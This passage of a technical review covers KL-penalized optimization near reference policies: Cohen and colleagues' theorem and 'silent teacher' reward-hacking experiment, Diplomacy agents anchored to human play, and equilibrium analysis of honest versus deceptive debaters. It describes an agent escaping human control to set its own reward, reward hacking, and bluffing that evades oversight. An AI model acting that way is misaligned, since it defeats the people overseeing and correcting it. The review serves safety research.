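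An optimizer can seek out such possibilities and make them common. Cohen and colleagues add that a program that searches for the actions with the highest expected reward can be short, even if the actions it finds are elaborate. This worries them because they expect near-maximal reward to be a bad sign when the reward is imperfect. In their main example, an agent can secure maximal reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting its own reward.

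### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an event E has just happened for the first time. Choose any target value v below the highest expected utility that the agent could achieve. The theorem guarantees that some policy exceeds v while its total KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life and whatever it observes, stays below

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) bits.

K stands for the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the utility function, which is very short if it just adds up rewards, and ξ is the probability that the Bayesian predictor gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The last term is there because the search needs to know when it has found a good enough policy. One can choose v to make the product v·ξ a simple number, perhaps at some cost in utility. A bit is 0.69 nats. (The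 paper's statement of the theorem divides Δ by log 2, but the last line of the proof multiplies by it, which gives the tighter bound used here.)

The proof pairs each program that might describe the demonstrator with a second program that runs the first until E happens and then switches to the optimizer. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first one's. The two make identical predictions before E happens, so the data up to then doesn't change the ratio of their weights. Since this holds for every program in the imitator's collection, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that act as the optimizer does when E happens. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimizer gives it, so the log-ratio can't exceed Δ bits.

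The bound is large for a single conversation. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, which is enough for fewer than four characters of ordinary code, and a search routine needs many more. The theorem is worrying because Δ doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life. If Δ were 10,000 bits, the switch would use at most 6,931 nats, which is only 0.0007 nats per action over ten million actions. The agent can also delay the switch, copying the imitator and using none of its KL budget until something simple and unprecedented occurs.

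Δ doesn't depend on the amount of training data either. More data only uses up simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in the last month of your life with the simplest in your second month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even log log t. The proof uses the event "the clock now reads T". However late it is, some later time has a very short description, such as 10 to the power of 10 billion. That time may be so far away that an agent with a limited life might never reach it. But Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving car developers have enormous datasets and keep meeting road conditions that aren't in them.

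Some other measures of distance would be worse, such as total variation, which is the amount of probability a policy moves from some outcomes to others. With a limit of 0.1, an optimizer can move ten percentage points of probability to the highest-reward act, even if the reference policy perfectly imitates people who never perform it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit only reward-optimal actions gain probability. A finite KL limit would at least prevent the policy from taking any act to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

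### The silent teacher

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model with no further training, as both the reference policy and the student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. A conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a similar problem with a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to exploit the grader on programming problems. A heavier KL penalty reduced the exploitation, but it also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained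 model's. Ziegler and colleagues had addressed the problem by adjusting the penalty coefficient, β, during training. The formula in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* limits each adjustment to 2%. This method steers the average KL across many outputs.

Cohen and colleagues instead built the limit into the policy. At every token, the network set what fraction of the conversation's remaining budget to use. The software then mixed the network's proposed probabilities with Mixtral's so that the divergence at that token equaled that share, and subtracted the log-ratio of the sampled token from the budget. The researchers raised the budget gradually to its final value over the first half of training. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because its agent collected much less reward than the others.

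With 20 nats, the teacher learned to leave its turns blank, and the student left its own turns blank in return. A blank reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, less than a cheerful reply, but blank turns are short, so more of them fit and the rewards add up. Thirty blank exchanges earn 15 points, while ten exchanges with text earn at most 10. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. Ten nats were too few to change the spacing or ensure that every turn was blank, but the teacher used almost all of them to move toward the same behavior.

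Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several blank turns, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more of them, so staying silent added almost nothing. As an invented example, suppose the reference policy leaves the first turn blank one time in 1,000, the second one time in ten if the first was blank, the third half the time, and every later one 95% of the time. Thirty blank turns then add up to 11.3 nats, and sixty to 12.8. If each turn were blank one time in 1,000 regardless of the earlier ones, thirty would add up to 207 nats.

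GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts from the reference policy and the trained teachers. The table shows which teacher it preferred in each pair and how often, with margins of error of two to five points.

| Pair | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy and 10-nat teacher | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference policy and 20-nat teacher | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
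| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

The teacher's behavior became simpler as well as worse, and reward hacking as usually understood would not necessarily make it simpler. Cohen and colleagues think their argument helps explain why true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### What the experiment tested

The argument has four steps: an imitator leaves probability on acts its demonstrators would never perform, an optimizer can amplify those acts, near-optimal policies are simple, and an imitator is especially likely to leave probability on simple behavior. Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify the third step. Silence was probably close to optimal for this reward, but that is not why it was simple. A different reward might have had a complicated optimal policy, and the experiment gives no reason to think that 10 or 20 nats would have been enough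 to reach it.

The evidence for the first step is indirect. If a policy always does something and has a divergence of 10 nats, its reference policy must do the same thing at least about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the trained teacher was probably more than 10 nats away from the people behind the training data, though it was within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is a guess about the data, and it is rough because the 10-nat teacher was only sometimes silent. Text from the web also has many blank fields and repeated lines, so Mixtral might be predicting its training data accurately when it continues a silence. In that case, the fault would lie in treating that data as a record of good teaching.

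The second step has the best support, because the transcripts show an optimizer using some KL divergence to redirect the reference policy and then following it with little more. This holds regardless of why Mixtral gave continued silence a high probability. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian reasoner, and the authors acknowledge that both it and their training process were too weak to show the failure the theorem describes. They expect more careful predictors to come closer to the idealized imitator, which would make the theorem more relevant to stronger models.

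### Total KL and KL per token

Cohen and colleagues then trained the teachers further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL available per token. The 10-nat teacher left about the same share of its turns blank as before, and the 20-nat teacher left a larger share blank. If KL per token determined how odd a policy looks, the longer conversations should have looked more normal. The 20-nat teacher was also silent much more often in the long conversations than the 10-nat teacher was in the short ones, although both had about 0.04 nats per token.

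The authors therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL. With a constant allowance per token, the total budget grows with the length of the output, but a single switch in behavior may need only a fixed amount.

Penalizing divergence over the whole sequence doesn't remove the problem. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that the gradient of such a penalty penalizes each token for all the divergence that follows it. But little divergence follows a switch to silence, so this adds little to the penalty for switching.

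Larger studies of trained models partly support this picture. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after two kinds of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. On text written by the trained models, the old and new predictions were almost the same at more than 83% of positions for one model, which was trained without a KL penalty, and 98% for the other. Differences were largest on average near the start of a response, as one would expect from an early switch, but large ones also appeared sporadically later on. When the team replaced a small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices, accuracy fell back to the original level. So some behavior needs repeated corrections, because the original model does not simply continue on the new course once it has started. Silence may be unusually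 easy to sustain.

In a long debate, a debater that bluffs may add most of its KL with the first false claim. Suppose a reference policy opens with a certain bluff once in 10,000 debates but, having made it, defends it in 99% of its later statements. Always making and defending the bluff uses 9.3 nats in a debate of ten statements and 10.2 nats in a debate of a hundred. If a developer allows 0.2 nats per statement, the short debate has a budget of 2 nats, enough to bluff at most 28% of the time, and the long debate has 20 nats, enough to bluff every time. Unlike the silent classroom, a debate has an opponent with a reason to interrupt. If the opponent exposes the bluff, the reference policy may tend to concede, and the debater would have to use more KL to persist. Honest play can also benefit when most of the KL comes at the start, since a debater that adopts a careful style of argument may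 then keep it with little further KL. A developer might also look for sudden peaks in KL and have someone check the statements where they occur, although a bluff that the reference policy often makes would produce no peak.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the reference policy with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator also weighs many hypotheses about the demonstrator. It shortlists the plausible ones and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, rather than an average. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

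Suppose a debater bluffs 0%, 5% or 10% of the time under three equally plausible hypotheses. The averaging imitator bluffs 5% of the time, and an optimizer can amplify that. The pessimistic imitator assigns 0% probability to bluffing and 90% to honest argument, and it asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. Any bluffing would then give the optimizer an infinite KL divergence from the imitator.

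The guarantee holds only if the true description of the demonstrator is on the shortlist. In that case, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The averaging imitator in the coin example lacked this property. A parameter α controls the length of the shortlist. If α is less than δ times the true description's prior weight, the true description stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Developers would have to estimate that prior weight.

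The imitator asks for help less often over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum, even over an infinite lifetime. In a toy simulation, their imitator considered about half a million hypotheses about the agent it was imitating as it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations it had to make. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

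Nobody knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model, so the teacher experiment has no pessimistic version. An ensemble of models could stand in for the shortlist, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every plausible hypothesis. A person must also remain available to answer the agent's questions. If the hypotheses disagree completely, every action has infinite KL divergence and the agent can only ask.

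The remedy may also prevent useful behavior that no person would show. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that if we can extrapolate reward to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. The first answered that reward can be extrapolated further, because a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to achieve either. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this and expect the approach to permit "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible. In debate, the remedy would discourage correct arguments that no human debater would have found.

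Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail, and suggested penalizing KL at several scales. A policy would then have to look normal both token by token and in a summary of the conversation. A summary of the silent lessons would certainly look strange, but the commenter noted that someone would need to test whether the probabilities reflect this.

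*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the requirement to stay near a human policy. Its agent maximizes expected reward almost all the time, but believes that rewards could fall to a large negative number, −L, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. In familiar situations, the agent has learned to expect good rewards. In a novel situation, it can't rule out −L, so its expected reward drops. If the expected reward falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that with a large enough L, the optimizer never brings about a given simple event before a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with every bit in the event's description. The agent is uncomputable, it avoids good novelties along with bad ones, and it might build a successor that lacks the restriction.

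*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that developers could run today, though Kalai, Kalai and Zamir don't present it as a response to Cohen and colleagues. Given k models, of which at least s are safe, the algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned one of those pictures, and abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1 and on none at R = 4.

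Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the output. Although models can easily agree on a yes-or-no verdict, two honest debaters would rarely write the same speech, so an imitator built from their agreement would have to ask for help during most of a debate.

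## Diplomacy agents tied to human play, and what anchoring does to a game

The worked examples so far kept the opponent fixed, but in a real debate the opponent may be learning too. The board game Diplomacy is the clearest test of a KL penalty in that situation, because researchers have trained similar agents with and without the penalty and had both play against people.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete on a map of Europe with 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centers. A player who controls 18 supply centers wins. In a draw, each player's score is the square of their center count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts, so equally good players average 14.3%. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold, move, carry another unit over water, or support another unit, including another player's. Support only works if it matches the other unit's order exactly.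 In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so allies have to guess each other's orders from shared habits.

### Self-play without human data

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, starting from random networks. One network estimates each player's expected score in a position, and another proposes orders. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so DORA searches only a short list for each player. It treats the turn as a one-move game, computes an approximate equilibrium over the listed orders, plays it, and trains both networks on the result. It also randomly changes the orders of a few neighboring units and adds the best variant to the list if that variant would beat the current equilibrium.

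In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. The seven-player results were very different. The table shows the average score of one agent against six copies of another.

| One copy of | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six human-initialized agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% (separate runs) | 2.2% |
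| Human-initialized agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

SearchBot is an older agent that uses networks trained on human games to search for good orders. The human-initialized agent learned by the same method as DORA, but it started with networks trained on human games, and throughout training it took its candidate orders from the original human-trained network.

A lone SearchBot scored very poorly among DORAs, yet a lone DORA scored below average among SearchBots. Two DORAs trained from different random seeds also did badly together. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play can settle into several incompatible equilibria, and that the starting point determines which one it reaches. For example, if two allies must choose who attacks and who supports, either choice works, but a player who expects the wrong one wastes the turn.

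The scores don't prove that each run reached an equilibrium. Even in the two-player game, where DORA beat the best human players, an opponent trained to exploit it won about 90% of the time. A debater that beats every human might have similar weaknesses.

### Searching close to a human policy

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added the penalty to the search for an equilibrium. Their method, piKL, starts from a policy τ that imitates human players. This is the reference policy, which they call the anchor. Each player maximizes its expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the anchor. (They write the coefficient as λ.)

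On every turn, the program simulates many rounds of the one-move game. In each round it samples an order for every player, then computes Q(a), the average score that order a would have earned against the others' orders so far. The next round's policy is

π(a) ∝ exp{[Q(a) + β log τ(a)] / (κ + β)},

where κ shrinks toward zero as the rounds accumulate. When κ is negligible, this has the form of the target distribution, τ(a) exp(Q(a)/β), with a reward that changes as the other players adjust.

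Jacob and colleagues measured how often each agent's top choice of order for a unit matched the human player's in 226 held-out games, and how well the agent scored against six copies of the imitation policy. At β = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. At β = 0.001, it beat unpenalized search by about 5% on score and about 6% on prediction. In a mixed pool of eight agents, this version had an average score of 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best agent without a penalty and 7.9% for the imitation policy. DORA predicted 29.1% of human orders, and the human-initialized agent predicted 37.8%.

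Jacob and colleagues prove that piKL's long-run divergence from the anchor is at most the largest possible reward divided by β. With scores between 0 and 1, that bound is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001, which is too loose to guarantee that play stays close to the anchor. Even so, a penalty this small helps, because the anchor still guides the choice between orders that the search rates as almost equal. At β = 0.001, an advantage of one percentage point in expected score multiplies an order's odds by 22,000, but an advantage of a tenth of a point multiplies them by only 2.7. Near-ties are often the choices where allies need a shared habit, and where small errors in the estimated scores would otherwise determine which order is chosen.

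Search near a human policy also helped in chess and Go, where there is no ally to coordinate with. It raised move-prediction accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% for a model of fairly strong chess players, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional Go, and it won more than 85% of games against the imitation policy. Standard tree search in these games approximately penalizes KL(τ, π), the opposite direction from piKL's penalty. Jacob and colleagues found that the direction mattered less than having some reasonable penalty.

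### Training with a fixed human anchor

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then added the penalty to DORA's training loop. They kept the anchor fixed throughout and called the resulting agent Diplodocus.

Diplodocus also replaces the single β with a range of values. During the search, it draws a β for each player in each round, which models some players as following habit and others as calculating. In most turns of a real game, it draws values from 0.0001 to 0.1 to predict the players but chooses its own orders with β = 0.0001. It therefore assumes that others stay fairly close to human habits and plays a strong reply, with almost no penalty for departing from those habits itself. On the first turn it uses larger values, so that its openings are more varied and more like those of people.

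The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with β values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. For comparison, they included BRBot, which learned to play as well as possible against six copies of the imitation policy.

In the tournament, 62 people played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. Players knew that an agent was present but not which player it was, and the organizers paid them by the hour so that nobody would profit from colluding. The table also gives each agent's score in a separate pool of other programs. The Elo rating adjusts for opponents' strength and the player's starting country.

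| Agent | Score among programs | Score among people | Elo | Rank of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% ± 3% | −20 | 32 |

The ranking includes only participants who played at least five games. Each agent played 50 games, and the margins are one standard error, so the tournament alone doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. The contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than these problems could easily explain, and games among the pool of programs give the same order with smaller errors. Three expert players who judged the games without knowing which agent was which each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and the one they would most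 like to cooperate with.

Bakhtin and colleagues initialized one agent with human-trained networks but trained it without a KL penalty, and it drifted away from human play as training went on. Diplodocus-High, which was trained with the penalty, improved its score while still predicting human moves well. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the approach to the cooperative card game Hanabi and never updates its anchor, to prevent the same drift.

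BRBot also trained against human-like players. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, its weakness is that it learned to exploit blunders that the imitation policy makes more often than people do. Much of the benefit of Diplodocus's penalty may therefore come from modeling the other players better, rather than from keeping the agent's own play near the anchor.

### When both players have a reference policy

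Diplomacy has too many players for the strongest theory, but debate usually has only two, and one debater's loss is the other's gain. Let W(π, ν) be the proposer's win rate when it plays π and the critic plays ν, with reference policies π₀ and ν₀. The proposer maximizes W − β·KL(π, π₀), and the critic maximizes 1 − W − β·KL(ν, ν₀). If we hold the critic fixed, the proposer's problem is the single-player one already solved, and the same is true with the roles reversed. At an equilibrium, both solutions hold at once:

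π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(W(y, ν)/β)

ν(z) ∝ ν₀(z) · exp(−W(π, z)/β).

Each debater's policy is its reference policy reweighted by how well each argument does against the other debater's current policy. *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games* (2024) derives the same product form for games with continuous movement, using a reference policy learned from human interaction.

For any β above zero, only one pair of policies satisfies both equations. To see why, combine the two objectives:

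F(π, ν) = W(π, ν) − β·KL(π, π₀) + β·KL(ν, ν₀).

The proposer maximizes F and the critic minimizes it. In such a game, if two pairs of policies are both equilibria, we can swap one proposer policy for the other and still have an equilibrium, so both proposer policies are best replies to the same critic. But the KL term makes F strictly concave in π, so the proposer has only one best reply to each critic, and the two proposer policies must be the same. The same argument applies to the critic.

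Economists call the special case in which both reference policies are uniform quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995. A player then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/β). *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) explains that the same behavior arises if players see their payoffs with random noise from a Gumbel distribution and pick the action that looks best. A uniform reference would make little sense for language models, because almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish. A pretrained reference limits the noisy choice to plausible text.

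### A two-by-two debate

Suppose the proposer can argue honestly or deceptively, and the critic can check the solution carefully or make a spurious attack. The payoffs are the proposer's win rates, invented for this example.

| Proposer | Careful check | Spurious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Deceptive | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The judge is good but not perfect. A careful check usually exposes deception, but a spurious attack on an honest solution succeeds half the time, and a spurious attack on a deceptive solution tends to miss the real flaw.

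Without a penalty, neither player can settle on one strategy. If the proposer is always honest, the critic does better with spurious attacks. The proposer then does better by deceiving, which makes careful checks worthwhile again. At equilibrium, the critic checks carefully 22% of the time, which makes honesty and deception equally good for the proposer. The proposer is honest 56% of the time, which makes careful checks and spurious attacks equally good for the critic.

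The next table adds the penalty and compares two proposers, one whose reference policy is honest 90% of the time and one whose reference policy is honest 10% of the time. In both cases, the critic's reference policy checks carefully only 5% of the time.

| β | Honest (from 90%) | Careful checks | Honest (from 10%) | Careful checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 4% | 9% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 3% | 29% | 37% |
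| 0.03 | 51% | 15% | 49% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 54% | 20% | 54% | 25% |
| No penalty | 56% | 22% | 56% | 22% |

The proposer's starting honesty still makes a difference of 32 percentage points at β = 0.1, but almost none at β = 0.03. A developer who relies on an honest reference policy therefore has to know whether the training's β is above or below that range.

The opponent's adaptation also changes the result. If the critic stayed at its 5% rate of careful checks, a proposer that started at 10% honesty would fall to 2% at β = 0.1. When the critic adapts, the proposer instead rises to 29%, because its dishonesty gives the critic a reason to check carefully, and those checks then reward honesty. The critic's reference policy matters for the same reason. If its reference rate of careful checks were 50% instead of 5%, the proposer that started at 90% honesty would fall to 78% instead of 61%. Fine-tuning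 the critic to check solutions properly before the game begins might therefore increase honesty as much as starting with a more honest proposer.

As β falls, honesty drops from 90% to 51%, then rises to 56%. A critic that rarely checks needs an extra incentive to check more often, and it gets one only when the proposer deceives more often than at the unpenalized equilibrium.

### Which equilibrium survives as the penalty shrinks

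This small debate has only one unpenalized equilibrium, so the reference policies lose all influence as β approaches zero. Many games have more than one. *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I* (2021) notes that, for a broad class of games, any limit of penalized equilibria as β approaches zero is an equilibrium of the original game. For a two-player zero-sum game, we can also work out which equilibrium the penalized ones approach.

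Let (π, ν) be the penalized solution for some β, and let (π̂, ν̂) be any equilibrium of the original game. Since π is the best penalized reply to ν, and ν to π, neither player would gain by switching to its part of the original equilibrium. Adding the two inequalities gives

W(π̂, ν) − W(π, ν̂) ≤ β · [KL(π̂, π₀) + KL(ν̂, ν₀) − KL(π, π₀) − KL(ν, ν₀)].

The left side can't be negative, because a proposer that plays its equilibrium strategy π̂ wins at least the value of the game against any critic, and no proposer can win more than that value against the critic's equilibrium strategy ν̂. The bracket is therefore at least zero, so the combined KL divergence of the two penalized policies from the reference policies is never larger than that of any exact equilibrium. As β shrinks, the penalized policies approach the equilibrium nearest to the reference policies in KL. Only one equilibrium can be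 nearest, because in these games any average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium and KL divergence is strictly convex.

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the proposer the same win rate, but they can differ in how often the proposer argues honestly. Suppose the proposer also has an obfuscated argument that wins exactly as often as an honest one against every critic. Any division of the 56% between honest and obfuscated arguments is then an equilibrium. If the reference policy gives nine honest arguments for every obfuscated one, the penalized solution keeps that ratio at every β, and as the penalty shrinks to zero it approaches 50% honest and 5.6% obfuscated. If the ratio were reversed, most of the 56% would be obfuscated. When two kinds of argument win equally often against every critic under the rules of debate, any nonzero penalty, however weak, keeps them in the same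 ratio as in the reference policy.

In sequential games, even the nearest equilibrium can be unsatisfactory, because it may depend on the opponent never making a mistake. In *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compute a modified quantal response equilibrium whose limit remains sensible when players make small random mistakes.

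The guarantee of a single solution also fails when players have to cooperate. Suppose two allies score 1 if they choose the same target and 0 otherwise, and each ally's reference policy chooses target A 80% of the time. At β = 0.3, the only equilibrium has both choosing A 99% of the time. Below about β = 0.22, a second stable equilibrium appears, in which both choose B. The penalty alone then no longer guarantees that they settle on the conventional choice, A, and the result depends on where the search begins.

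This threshold is proportional to the stakes. If agreeing on a target adds only 0.05 to each ally's score, any β above about 0.011 leaves A as the only equilibrium. Diplodocus modeled some of the other players with a β of 0.1. That may have been enough to keep its predictions close to human conventions, while its own much smaller β let it pick strong replies. No theorem shows this for seven players, so the evidence comes from the games it played.

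### Reaching the penalized equilibrium, or moving past it

A single solution is only useful if training finds it. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, study an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. At each step, a player maximizes its expected reward minus two penalties, one for moving away from a fixed "magnet" policy ρ and one for moving away from its own current policy πₜ:

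πₜ₊₁ = argmax { E[qₜ] − β·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, πₜ) }.

Here qₜ is the value of each action against the opponent's current policy and η is the step size. The solution is

πₜ₊₁ ∝ [πₜ · ρ^(βη) · exp(η·qₜ)]^(1/(1+βη)).

If the policy stops changing, πₜ₊₁ equals πₜ and the update simplifies to π ∝ ρ exp(q/β). The magnet ρ therefore acts as the reference policy, and the point where both players' policies stop changing is the penalized equilibrium.

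Sokota and colleagues prove that if both players update this way with a small enough step size, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ per step. For payoffs of at most 1, the largest step size the proof allows is η = β, so halving the distance takes about 0.69/β² steps, or roughly 70 steps at β = 0.1 and 7,000 at β = 0.01. With no penalty, the simplest form of the method can circle the equilibrium forever or move away from it. These results support the hope that a penalty would stop debaters from cycling between honesty and deception.

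The proof requires exact payoffs and, for games with several turns, a particular form of penalty on the whole strategy. Language-model training usually penalizes each decision separately. Sokota and colleagues found that training with separate penalties converged in four small games, but they had no guarantee that it would. They also made a neural-network version of their method by changing the KL term in PPO, the algorithm that Gao and colleagues used. In two board games with hidden information, longer training with the modified PPO made the agent harder to exploit, but longer training with ordinary PPO didn't reliably do so.

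Researchers who want an exact equilibrium can gradually lower β or update the reference strategy. *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023) holds the reference fixed until play has nearly settled, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. *NashPG* (2025) also refines its reference in rounds. In the two-by-two debate at β = 0.1, the proposer that started at 90% honesty ends the first round at 61%. Resetting both players' references after each round then gives 39%, 46%, 55% and 57%, and play settles at 56%, by which point the honest starting model no longer has any influence.

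Diplodocus and the Hanabi agents kept their anchors fixed to prevent this. An exact equilibrium is the safer aim if the rules of debate make honesty win, because the reference policy's faults disappear along with its strengths. But if the judge makes errors that debaters can exploit, a fixed anchor at least delays the damage.

### The consensus game

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same algorithm to get better answers from a language model without training it. The answer a model generates often differs from the one it judges correct, so the paper treats generating and judging as two players in a game. A coin flip decides whether the generator should give a correct or an incorrect answer. The generator picks an answer from a list, and the discriminator, which sees only that answer, guesses the result of the flip. Both score 1 if the guess is right.

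The generator and discriminator can agree on false answers. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator could say "Nairobi" when told to answer correctly and "Honolulu" when told to answer incorrectly, and a discriminator that expected this would always guess which instruction the generator had received. The researchers therefore penalize each player's KL divergence from an initial policy built from the language model's probabilities, using a coefficient of 0.1 for both players.

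With two candidate answers, the game has the same structure as the allies' choice of target. If both initial policies favor Honolulu with a probability above about 86%, the Nairobi equilibrium disappears. At 80% it still exists, and in it the generator gives "Nairobi" as the correct answer 96% of the time. The algorithm would still find the right answer at 80%, because it starts from the initial policies, which favor Honolulu. But if both initial policies favored Nairobi, the algorithm would make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

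On a set of hard science questions, choosing the answer that LLaMA-7B (7 billion parameters) rated most probable was right 47.3% of the time. The discriminator alone scored 42.7%. After the game, the discriminator scored 58.3%, compared with 53.0% for PaLM (540 billion parameters). Most of this gain came before any search for an equilibrium. The initial generator, which compares each answer's probability under a request for a correct answer with its probability under a request for an incorrect one, already scored 56.5%. On grade-school mathematics, the game did not beat a majority vote by more than the margin of error.

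The game can also make a good player less accurate. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers with the 13-billion-parameter model, the discriminator alone scored 69.2%, the usual generator 60.2%, and both players 61.1% after the game. Tying the discriminator more tightly to its initial policy, with a coefficient of 1.0, and the generator more loosely, with 0.01, raised the discriminator's score to 70.6%. Jacob and colleagues could choose these values because they had the correct answers. In a debate on questions whose answers nobody can check, a developer would have to decide in advance which player's initial policy to trust more.

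### Smooth best responses in debate

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies noisy choice directly to debate. A debater has too many possible sentences to list, so the paper assumes an oracle that returns the best reply to the opponent's past play. Exact best replies aren't enough for efficient learning in general, because an opponent can keep exploiting them. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before picking a reply, a player's total shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy grows only with √(T log N), where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of possible actions. The logarithm of N is manageable even when N is astronomically large.

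The researchers ran debates on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. Only the debaters could see the passage. After each of up to five rounds, the judge assigned a probability to each answer. The researchers tried adding noise to the probabilities the debaters saw, sampling the debaters' words at random instead of always choosing the most likely ones, and doing both. Each change made the judge choose the correct answer more often, and the combination did best, with p = 0.045 on a one-sided test.

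That is weak evidence. With three variants, correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the significance. The debaters also didn't learn between debates, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem about learning. Nor is the noise a KL penalty toward a reference policy, though random sampling does keep a debater closer to the model's own distribution than always picking the most likely word would.

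Later work on language models has made the penalized game the training objective. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), two policies each write a response and a model of human preferences picks the better one, much like a debate with one speech per side. The paper adds a KL penalty partly because the preference model may be accurate only near the reference policy, and it proves that the penalized game has a single equilibrium. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends the result to conversations and shows that the outputs with nonzero probability are exactly the same under the equilibrium policy as under the reference policy. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the later game-based algorithms it reviews aim at this equilibrium. With the same reference policy and β, a better algorithm will get closer to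 the equilibrium, but the equilibrium will still depend just as much on the model that training started from.

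## Debates optimized by picking the best of N samples

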